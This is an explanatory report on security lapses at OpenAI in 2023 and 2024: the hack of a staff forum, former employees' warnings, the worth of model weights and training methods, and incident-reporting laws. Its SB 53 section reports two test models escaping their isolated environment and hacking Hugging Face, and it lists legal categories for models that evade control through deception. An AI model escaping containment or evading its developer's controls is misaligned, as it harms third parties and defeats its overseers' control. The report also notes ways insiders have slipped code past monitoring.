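# Former employees' accounts of security lapses at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

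## What OpenAI had to protect, and who gave the accounts

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Between June and September 2024, three accounts of its security became public. A newspaper reported that a hacker had got into the company's internal messages in early 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, said that he had warned members of its board about foreign espionage and that the warning was part of the reason for his dismissal. William Saunders, a former engineer, told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of colleagues could have stolen the company's most advanced systems. OpenAI has acknowledged the hack, but it denies that the warning led to Aschenbrenner's dismissal and rejects his description of its security.

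### The company in 2023

OpenAI "studies, builds, and deploys" artificial intelligence, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023). It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023, so the hack came as the research laboratory was becoming a mass-market business. The staff was still small, at about 770 in November 2023. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview from June 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the number of researchers at a couple of hundred.

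A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. Its board of directors was responsible for holding the company to its stated mission of building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) safely and for general benefit. The board could also dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. Because the directors could, on paper, overrule management, an employee worried about security might take the concern to them.

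### Four things worth stealing

The most valuable file at such a company holds the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) puts this file at several terabytes for a leading model, which makes copying it out difficult but possible. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the research team, the months of work or the money that went into it. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, but estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, or internal layout, but might work that out from the weights. The thief could then retrain the model for other purposes and use it without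 the company's restrictions or monitoring.

Source code is the set of programs the company uses to train its models and serve them to customers. A thief with the chips and data to run it can reuse years of engineering, and any thief can search it for flaws that allow further access. Code takes up far less space than weights. Aschenbrenner told Patel that a Google employee had got AI code past Google's monitoring by pasting it into Apple's note-taking app and exporting the notes as a PDF. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a Google insider, of taking large volumes of confidential material in 2022 and 2023, much of it about Google's AI chips. According to Toner, he was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

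Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to design and train models. Toner points out that a single sentence in a document or chat message may be enough to reveal one. Researchers also take this knowledge with them when they change employers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains that stolen weights give the thief one working model at once, while a stolen method improves every model the thief trains from then on. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen this technique before it was published could have made any language model they trained much more usable.

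The value of such a lead depends on who steals it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a few years' worth of secrets could substitute for a great many chips. But a thief without chips, data and engineers could make little direct use of a training recipe and would have to sell it. Some secrets also lose their value within weeks because another laboratory finds the same trick.

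Specialists differ on whether weights or secrets deserve more worry. RAND's 2024 study concentrated on weights, partly because they are easier to defend. The file is huge, and most staff can use a model without being able to copy it, whereas an engineer can memorise an architecture. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that people underrated the secrets. He told Patel that the theft of GPT-4's weights would not matter much, and that the reason to start protecting weights at once was that defences good enough for later, far more powerful models would take time to build. His view implies that the greater danger in 2023 was losing the knowledge of how to build the next model, rather than the current product.

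Customer data includes people's conversations with ChatGPT, their account details and the files that businesses upload. A thief could use it for fraud, blackmail or spying on the customers, but not to help build AI, so the harm falls mainly on people outside the company. In a small case from July 2024, reported by Fortune (2024), the engineer Pedro José Pereira Vieito found that ChatGPT's Mac app stored users' conversations as plain text, which a hacker could easily read. OpenAI then issued a version that encrypted them.

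### Access controls, vulnerabilities, insiders and exfiltration

A doctor's surgery can illustrate the terms that recur in all the accounts. It keeps patient files in a locked room, which the doctors and the records clerk can open with their key cards but the cleaner cannot. The access controls are the rules about who can enter and the lock that enforces them. If the latch wears out and the door opens to anyone who pushes hard, that is a vulnerability, even if nobody ever pushes. The insider threat is the risk that the clerk, who is allowed in the room, photocopies files for a private investigator, or that a stranger steals the clerk's card and uses it to get in. Exfiltration is the removal of the copies from the building.

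OpenAI keeps its information on servers, in code repositories and in message channels. Its access controls are technical rules on which people or programs may read, copy or change that information. RAND describes several ways to get past such rules. An attacker may obtain a valid password, often by tricking its owner, or exploit a flaw in the software that checks permissions. An attacker may also avoid the check altogether because someone configured a server wrongly or left a less protected copy of the data elsewhere.

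Of these three accounts, only the one of the 2023 hack involves exfiltration. The hacker took details from employees' discussions. Saunders spoke of vulnerabilities through which staff could have taken GPT-4, but did not allege that anyone had. Aschenbrenner's memo concerned the risk of theft by foreign actors. None of these sources asserts that somebody stole GPT-4.

### Who might do the stealing

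RAND compared attackers by sorting their operations into five levels based on people, time and money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same scale for algorithmic secrets.

| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hacker | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
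| 3 | Criminal group or industrial spies; also an insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Many foreign intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

In the table, RAND puts a disgruntled employee on the same level as a ten-person gang, because the employee's access makes up for having far fewer resources and because defending against either takes a similar investment. The 32 experts RAND interviewed for the 2024 study generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

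A lone hacker is the weakest attacker on the scale but can still do damage. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged several methods feasible even at this level, including using exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and trickery. These methods exploit the defender's carelessness and need little skill. OpenAI's executives believed that the intruder of 2023 was a private individual, and the target, an online staff forum, is consistent with that.

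Rivals have less need to break in, because they can hire a competitor's researchers, who bring what they know with them. They can also question a competitor's public model at scale and train their own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Toner cites Anthropic, another AI company, which reported that three Chinese firms had done this through more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges. Distillation shortens the work of building a competing model, but it does not give the rival the original model's weights.

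Aschenbrenner had state attackers in mind, and OpenAI has since described one attempt that may have been the work of a state. In 2024 a suspected China-based group, SweetSpecter, posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed staff attachments containing malware that could take screenshots and steal data. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI said its filters had stopped the emails before they reached employees' corporate inboxes. The attempt shows that OpenAI was a target, but it is poor evidence of the state of the company's defences a year earlier, and the only account of it comes from OpenAI.

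### Where the accounts come from

The New York Times published the story of the hack on 4 July 2024, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran it as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The story relies on two sources. The reporter calls them only "people familiar with the incident" and gave them anonymity because they were discussing sensitive information. They may be former employees, but they could equally be current employees, directors or outside advisers. They knew what executives had told a staff meeting and why the company had kept quiet, so they were either close to events or in touch with people who were.

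An OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, acknowledged the incident on the record in the Times story, but the details of what the hacker reached and took depend on the story's other sources. Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, classes the hack as a theft of algorithmic secrets in her 2026 testimony, but she cites the Times for it, so her testimony isn't independent confirmation. The Times was suing OpenAI over copyright when it published the story, which discloses the lawsuit.

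Aschenbrenner spoke at length, under his own name, about his own experience. He had been on the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to work on controlling AI more capable than people. His account is good evidence of what he wrote and what managers told him, but weaker evidence of their motives. Patel opened the interview by introducing him as a friend and saying he was launching an investment firm. The same day, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the coming of superhuman AI and the contest with China over it. He later turned the essays into what Fortune (2025) called "an investment thesis for a hedge fund". He therefore had a professional interest in the claim that AI companies are easy to steal from. He also says he gave up equity worth close to a million dollars because he would not sign a non-disclosure agreement, which, if true, supports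 his sincerity. Later press reports, such as Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, retell the interview and add no second witness. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment.

Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, says he spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff and resigned because he had lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence on its own. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists him as one of four witnesses before its Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, with a former Google researcher, a policy adviser from Berkeley, and Toner. As an engineer, he was well placed to know what his own permissions would have let him do. He also testified to argue for regulation and legal protection of whistleblowers,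 and his remark about security is a small part of that case.

### Timeline

- **Early 2023:** A hacker enters OpenAI's internal messaging systems and takes details of its technology.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- **April 2023:** Executives tell employees about the hack at a staff meeting; they also inform the board.
- **July 2023:** OpenAI announces the Superalignment team, whose first members include Aschenbrenner.
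- **Later in 2023, exact dates not public:** Aschenbrenner writes his security memo and, after a security incident that he has not identified, shares it with some board members.
- **About September 2023:** Aschenbrenner writes a separate brainstorming document on safety and security; he shares it with three outside researchers, which OpenAI later treats as a leak.
- **November 2023:** The board dismisses Altman, who returns within days.
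- **18 December 2023:** OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on the safeguards that dangerous capabilities require.
- **April 2024:** OpenAI dismisses Aschenbrenner.
- **May 2024:** OpenAI dissolves the Superalignment team.
- **4 June 2024:** Aschenbrenner gives his account in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024); on the same day current and former employees of AI companies, Saunders among them, publish an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".
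- **4 July 2024:** The New York Times reports the hack.
- **17 September 2024:** Saunders testifies to the Senate subcommittee.

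## The 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messages

A July 2024 New York Times article, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, is still the main public account of the early 2023 hack. Most later reports repeat it, and OpenAI has added only a few sentences.

### From the intrusion to the staff meeting

The hacker got into an online forum where employees talked about OpenAI's latest technologies, and took details from those discussions. The Times did not report how many messages the hacker read or copied, or which projects they concerned. The breach happened shortly before or after OpenAI released GPT-4, but nobody has said publicly whether the messages covered the model's design.

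According to the Times's two anonymous sources, the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. If they are right, the hacker did not reach the model weights or the training code. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* attributes a similar claim to the company, that the hacker got neither source code nor customer data. Investigators usually check such a claim by searching the activity logs of the other systems for the intruder's account, device or network address. This search can miss an intrusion if the logs are incomplete, and an intruder can sometimes use a forum to reach a company's other systems. Jungco (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*, reports that security researchers did this in 2026, going from a forum flaw to OpenAI's internal systems in under three days.

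In April 2023, executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in the San Francisco offices and also informed the board. OpenAI later confirmed both. A spokesperson wrote in an email to TechRepublic, which Vumetric's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024) reposted in part, that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying" problem. The wording suggests that OpenAI found a particular weakness, perhaps a software flaw, a wrong setting or a sign-in process that accepted a stolen password.

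Some reports, including those by The Blaze and Techstrong, date the hack to April 2023, but they seem to have used the date of the staff meeting where it was announced. The Times placed the intrusion only in early 2023, so weeks or even months may have passed before the announcement. Outsiders cannot judge how quickly OpenAI noticed the intruder without knowing the length of that interval.

The news alarmed some employees, who feared that China or another foreign adversary could steal technology that might one day endanger US national security. They also wondered how seriously the company took security. Morris (2024) wrote in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* that the breach led to Aschenbrenner's memo, but the Times reported only that the memo came afterwards. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company had dealt with the incident and informed the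 board before Aschenbrenner joined. She said that OpenAI disagreed with his description of the incident, but the Times did not quote her on which parts it disputed.

No public source explains how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted or who the hacker was. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose summary of the story Insurance Journal published as *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports*. Later that summer the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered US lawmakers' questions about safety in a letter. The commitments that NDTV reported from the letter concerned computing power for safety research and agreements that stop former staff from criticising the company, not the breach.

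A criminal case over the 2023 breach might have revealed more about it. In October 2026, the Justice Department announced charges against an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, for allegedly hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), the court papers include a still from surveillance video and describe how he used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. OpenAI did not report the 2023 breach to any law enforcement agency, and no comparable court record of it has come to light.

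### Why OpenAI kept quiet

The Times's sources said the executives decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also judged that national security was not at risk, since they took the intruder for a private person and knew of no ties between that person and any foreign state.

The point about customers has some merit. Companies announce breaches mainly so that people whose data was stolen can change their passwords or watch for fraud. If the hacker took only employees' discussions about models, OpenAI's customers did not need to do either. A public statement might even have helped the hacker by confirming to potential buyers that the messages were genuine.

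But the absence of customer data is a poor measure of the loss. OpenAI could have used the same reasoning to keep quiet about a theft of GPT-4's weights, which are not customer data either. The reasoning also overlooks non-customers with a stake in OpenAI's security, such as other AI companies that may have had the same weakness and officials who worry about espionage.

*OpenAI's Undisclosed Security Breach*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued that AI companies should promptly tell the public about any breach or vulnerability. That probably goes too far for a vulnerability that hasn't been fixed, because other attackers could exploit it once they read about it. But OpenAI says it fixed the problem, and after that this reason for secrecy no longer applied.

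The executives told the board and a staff of several hundred about the breach. Any of these people could have gone to a reporter, but the Times did not publish its story until more than fourteen months after the staff meeting.

The executives saw no threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual. That belief is a weaker reason for not calling the FBI, because breaking into a company's computers is a federal crime whoever does it, and the FBI pursues lone hackers as well as foreign agents. Whether any law required OpenAI to report the crime is a separate question.

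### Working out who broke in

In computer security, attribution means identifying an intruder. A company normally starts with its own logs, which can show the account the intruder used and the time and network address of each visit. The address rarely identifies a person directly, because intruders tend to connect through a rented server, a privacy service or a hacked computer. Investigators therefore also compare the intruder's tools and servers with those of known groups.

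The intruder's behaviour offers further clues. Someone who boasts online or asks for money looks like a private hacker, while someone who stays quiet for months and copies research on one subject looks more like a spy. Sometimes the best evidence is a message from the hacker, such as a ransom demand.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge it. The executives may have had good evidence, for instance if the hacker had contacted the company. They may instead have inferred from a crude method of entry that the hacker was an amateur, which would be a weak inference because state hackers also use crude methods when those are enough.

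Establishing that a hacker has no ties to a government is also much harder than finding no known ties. A government can pay a freelance hacker without the payment appearing in the victim's logs. Proof would be in bank records, private messages and internet providers' files, which the police can obtain with a court order but a company usually cannot.

Alfozan's case illustrates the difficulty. AsiaOne reported that a member of the Saudi royal family kept in regular touch with him and tried to hire him for an AI company about to start in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI employed Alfozan and presumably knew far more about him than about an unidentified intruder, yet the contact became public only after federal agents arrested him on a charge that is still unproven. If OpenAI decided not to call the FBI because it believed no state was involved in the 2023 breach, its reasoning was partly circular, since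 the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to test that belief.

Even if the executives were right that the hacker worked alone, the hacker could still have sold the messages or given them away. Text files are easy to copy, and OpenAI could not be sure of getting every copy back. For a thief without the chips to use the information, the obvious way to profit is to sell the messages, perhaps to a rival company, a broker or an intelligence agency.

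The messages would not have been easy to sell, though. A lone hacker may not recognise which messages matter, a buyer needs some proof that they are genuine, and an American company that bought them would risk prosecution. The Times did not report a sale, a ransom demand or any publication of the messages. That is mild evidence that the hacker did little with them, but a private sale might leave no public trace.

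Employees who worried about China could cite other cases. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress that Chinese hackers had used his company's systems to launch a wide-ranging attack on federal government networks. Such attacks make it plausible that a state would want OpenAI's messages, but they are not evidence that this hacker worked for one.

### What the conversations were worth

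Kevin Townsend, who wrote SecurityWeek's article, called the incident a "relatively insignificant breach", assuming it was no worse than the company had told its employees. According to The Blaze, the news site TechCrunch also considered the theft minor compared with what the hacker might have reached, such as models in progress, internal systems and secret roadmaps. TechCrunch's Devin Coldewey still regarded AI companies as exceptionally attractive targets. In the extract that Low (2024) reposted in *GenAI Training Datasets Are A Very Valuable and Vulnerable Hacker Target*, his reasons include the companies' high-quality training data and bulk user data, neither of which this hacker obtained, according to the Times.

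There was also little reason in 2023 to fear what a thief could do with the technology. Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told the Times in June 2024 that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. She said it might help a bad actor later, but called that speculative. The Times also cited studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others in which AI was not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. These assessments concern the harm people could do with the models of the time, whereas a rival laboratory or a foreign government would have wanted the messages to help it build better models sooner.

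Text alone can help a competitor. Researchers tell one another which methods worked, which failed and what settings they used, and a competitor who learns of a failed experiment can avoid the cost of repeating it. AsiaOne's report cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said that the company had kept much of its research documentation on the messaging service Slack and the code-hosting site GitHub. Some employees worried that a determined outsider could find crucial information there. OpenAI says that it has since restricted access to sensitive work. It is unknown whether the forum that the hacker reached in 2023 held such documents.

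Anthropic's recent statements support the view that methods are worth stealing. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He added that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish said the same day that more efficient training lets a model reach a higher level with the same computing power or less, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026).

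If methods account for most of the gains, a laboratory that leaks its methods loses much of its lead. But Kaplan was writing more than three years after the breach and relied mainly on Anthropic's own models, so his statement is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's messages. He also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If he is right, a thief without chips could make only limited use of stolen methods.

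Anthropic has also acted as though written descriptions of research could help a competitor. In the autumn of 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company may redact a report for other reasons, such as avoiding embarrassment, but METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

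The value of a stolen message depends on its subject. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models to measure how much progress came from better data and how much from better model recipes, which cover choices such as the architecture and the learning schedule. They combined a published recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from different years, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient in its use of computing power, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

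On those figures, a message about how OpenAI filtered its training text could be worth more than one about a model's architecture. The Times described the stolen material only as details about the design of OpenAI's technologies, which could mean either. The experiment is a rough guide at best, because its largest training runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the 10^26 that Kaplan mentioned. It also used public recipes, while a hacker in a staff forum would be looking for unpublished ones.

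The messages might have saved a competitor some money on computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that computing needs halve about every eight months. At that pace, a leak that moves a rival's methods forward by *m* months would save the rival roughly 1 − 2^(−*m*/8) of its computing bill. One month would save about 8 per cent, or about $6.5 million on a training run that costs $78 million, the figure RAND cites for GPT-4. Eight months would save half the bill, or $39 million.

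The loss may have been nothing, if the hacker never shared the messages or found only small talk, or it may have been worth tens of millions of dollars to a well-equipped laboratory. Townsend and TechCrunch could well be right that it was small. Weights or an unreleased model, which the hacker did not get, would certainly have been worth more, but that does not show how much the messages were worth. Their value depends on their contents, which OpenAI has not described. Other laboratories have now had more than three years to find any secret methods the messages contained.

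### Matt Knight's replies

OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times in an interview, "We started investing in security years before ChatGPT." He said the company was still working to understand the risks, stay ahead of them and become more resilient.

Some of the fear of espionage concerned foreign staff, but federal and California law prohibit OpenAI from excluding people because of their nationality. Policy researchers had warned that barring foreign talent could seriously slow American AI. Knight told the Times that the company needed "the best and brightest minds", and that this brought some risks it had to work out.

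Neither remark, as the Times quoted it, deals with the break-in. The comment on hiring is about employees, and nothing in the Times story suggests that the hacker was one. The claim of early investment may well be true, but AsiaOne's five sources said that some employees were already raising concerns about security before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A hacker still got into OpenAI's staff forum in early 2023 through a weakness that the company later had to fix.

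## Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

No law in force in early 2023 seems to have required OpenAI to tell anyone outside the company about the breach. A similar breach in late 2026 would probably not have to be reported either, even though California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted laws since the breach that make AI developers report serious incidents. Those laws mostly cover injuries and dangerous behaviour by AI models, not hackers reading researchers' messages.

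The table applies each rule to the breach as reported, in which a hacker took staff discussions of model design from a private company but did not take customer data or model weights. The last column applies the rules to a hypothetical theft of a leading model's weights. It covers theft by outsiders and by employees, because none of the rules treats them differently.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Messages stolen | Weights stolen |
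|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State data-breach laws (California's as the example) | Theft of certain kinds of personal data | No unreasonable delay; 30 days since January 2026 | The people affected; also the attorney general if there are more than 500 | No duty | No duty |
| Securities and Exchange Commission rule, from December 2023 | An incident that matters to a listed company's investors | Four business days after the company decides that it matters | The public | No duty for a private company | No duty for a private company |
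| Referral to the FBI | None | None | FBI | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, police or another suitable authority | No duty | Only if someone dies or is hurt |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | No duty | Only if someone dies or is hurt |
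| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days for such a breach | EU AI Office | Probably no duty | Probably a duty, if the company signed the code |

### The rules of 2023

Every US state has a law on breaches of personal data. California's law covers a person's name combined with a sensitive detail, such as a Social Security number or medical record, and a username combined with its password. A company that loses such data unencrypted must notify the people affected. A discussion of how to train a model contains no such data, and neither does a file of weights.

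The Times's sources said that the hacker took nothing about customers or partners, but they did not mention employees. If someone had pasted their login and password into the forum, OpenAI might have had to notify them. It would have had to inform California's attorney general only if the theft affected more than 500 Californians, and OpenAI had several hundred employees in total at the time.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, adopted its rule on cyber incidents in July 2023, after the breach. The rule requires a listed company to publicly disclose an incident if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The trade site Tech Jack Solutions gives the deadline as four business days. OpenAI had no listed shares, so the rule would not have applied even if it had come earlier. A listed company in the same position would have had to decide whether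 the breach was important enough to disclose, because investors may care about the loss of design secrets even when customers have lost nothing.

Reporting to the FBI was voluntary. US law does not generally require victims to report a crime. Actively concealing a felony can be an offence, but silence alone is not.

The crime the company would be reporting depends on who the thief is. An outsider who breaks in violates the main federal hacking law. But the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not violate that law by misusing files they are entitled to open. An engineer who copied weights he had permission to open would more likely be charged with stealing trade secrets, as the Google engineer Linwei Ding was. In either case, the company could choose whether to call the FBI.

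### California's injury requirement

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report any of four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control;
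- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The 2023 breach fits none of these. A person did the hacking, the hacker did not reach the weights, and nobody has reported an injury.

Even a theft of weights must be reported only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign agency copied OpenAI's best model and quietly used it to speed up its own research, OpenAI would have no duty to report the theft. The financial loss would not create one either, because the billion-dollar test applies only when a model does one of the listed things, and a fall in a company's share price does not count.

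This makes the 15-day deadline less useful than it looks. The 15 days start when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, and a theft of weights becomes one only when somebody is hurt, perhaps years later. The developer would also have to learn that the stolen copy, and not some other model, had contributed to the injury.

The 24-hour rule also may not cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the act's definition of a critical safety incident does not include such a theft. A court might read the act more broadly, since the legislature asked for it to be interpreted liberally.

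An employee's theft leads to the same result. The definition covers exfiltration as well as access, so it appears to include an engineer who takes a file they were only allowed to open. SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from both insiders and outsiders. A theft might reveal that a company had broken its own published rules. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for that violation, but not for the company's failure to report the theft.

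The legislature amended the bill to narrow the wording, limiting certain kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, would have required developers to report a theft of weights within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had yet been hurt. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

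SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that, so OpenAI would not have to report a theft of GPT-4's weights even if someone used the weights to kill people. Kaplan has said that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power, so some newer models may also fall below the threshold. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to change the definition of covered models.

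An early test of the law came in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), but OpenAI disclosed it anyway. If an AI model's attack on another company was not reportable, a person's theft of OpenAI's messages very likely would not be either.

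In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its proposal would require developers to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development and to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and one expert thought the new request might also help the company by creating an obstacle for competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The proposal would not have made the 2023 breach reportable, because OpenAI was the victim and no model did the hacking.

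### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. Legislators have since amended it to bring it closer to California's law. Under the act's definition of an incident, as KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* describes it, access to model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, the same condition as in California's law.

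New York's deadline is stricter, however. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the duty to report within 72 hours depends on a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. This would make it harder for a company to delay a report by prolonging its investigation. Illinois will also allow 72 hours, and companies will report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's.

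Congress could still replace all three state laws. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would override state AI laws.

Probably only the European rules would require a developer to tell a government about a theft of weights before anyone was hurt. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so GPT-4 would probably qualify.

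The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to consequences such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. The weakness in 2023 was in a staff forum, not an AI system, so the breach probably falls outside this definition, even if a lawyer could argue that the theft of a trade secret is serious harm to property.

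The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains more detailed duties. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to show how they comply with the act, and OpenAI did so in 2025. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. Under the code, such breaches include the exfiltration of model weights, whether by a person or by the model itself.

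The five days start when the company learns that its model was involved in the incident. An ordinary theft of weights probably counts, because if copying a model did not involve it, the code would have needed to mention only models that copy themselves. The thief could also be an employee, because the code requires companies to address insider risks, as ASIS International, an association of security professionals, points out. The theft of messages from a forum is harder to count as such an incident, because it involves no model.

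The European rules therefore require companies to report breaches that expose model weights but not those that expose only messages, while the American state laws require a report only if someone is injured. Neither set of rules does much to cover algorithmic secrets.

### Secrecy or a confidential report

A company has good reasons not to publicise a theft of this kind. US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and the secret loses most of its value once competitors know it. Publishing the contents of the stolen messages would give every rival what the hacker had taken. Disclosure may also help other attackers by revealing that there was a way in and which systems hold valuable material. Even the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule lets a company leave out technical details that would impede its response, and lets the US attorney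 general delay a filing that would endanger national security or public safety.

These arguments are much weaker against a confidential report to the government. California's reporting form asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. A company can complete the form without revealing a training method. The California Legislature also exempted the reports from the state's public records law and told officials to consider trade secrets and security before sharing them. The state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. A report still creates another copy of sensitive information, and Chinese hackers have broken into federal networks before, so it makes sense to keep the description short.

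A report also lets the government do things the company cannot. The FBI can investigate the intruder, and officials who hear from several laboratories may notice that the same person is attacking all of them. Dixon and Frase (2024) complained in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that the United States had no concerted effort to collect such information and use it to improve safety policy.

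The speed of reporting also matters. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission wants companies to keep records in advance because evidence is often scattered and easily lost or overwritten. Some of the evidence an investigator would have wanted may have been gone by the time the 2023 breach became public.

Deciding what a law should make companies report is harder. A duty to report every leak of an algorithmic secret would cover misdirected emails and careless conversations, and officials would struggle to find the serious cases. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look too closely. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that California has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information, and that it will need to ensure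 that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

Model weights are fairly simple to cover because they are an identifiable file. A law could require a confidential report whenever someone steals them, even if the theft has not yet caused harm. For algorithmic secrets, a workable rule might cover break-ins by outsiders to systems where staff discuss or store unpublished research. That rule would have applied to the 2023 breach but would exclude ordinary leaks.

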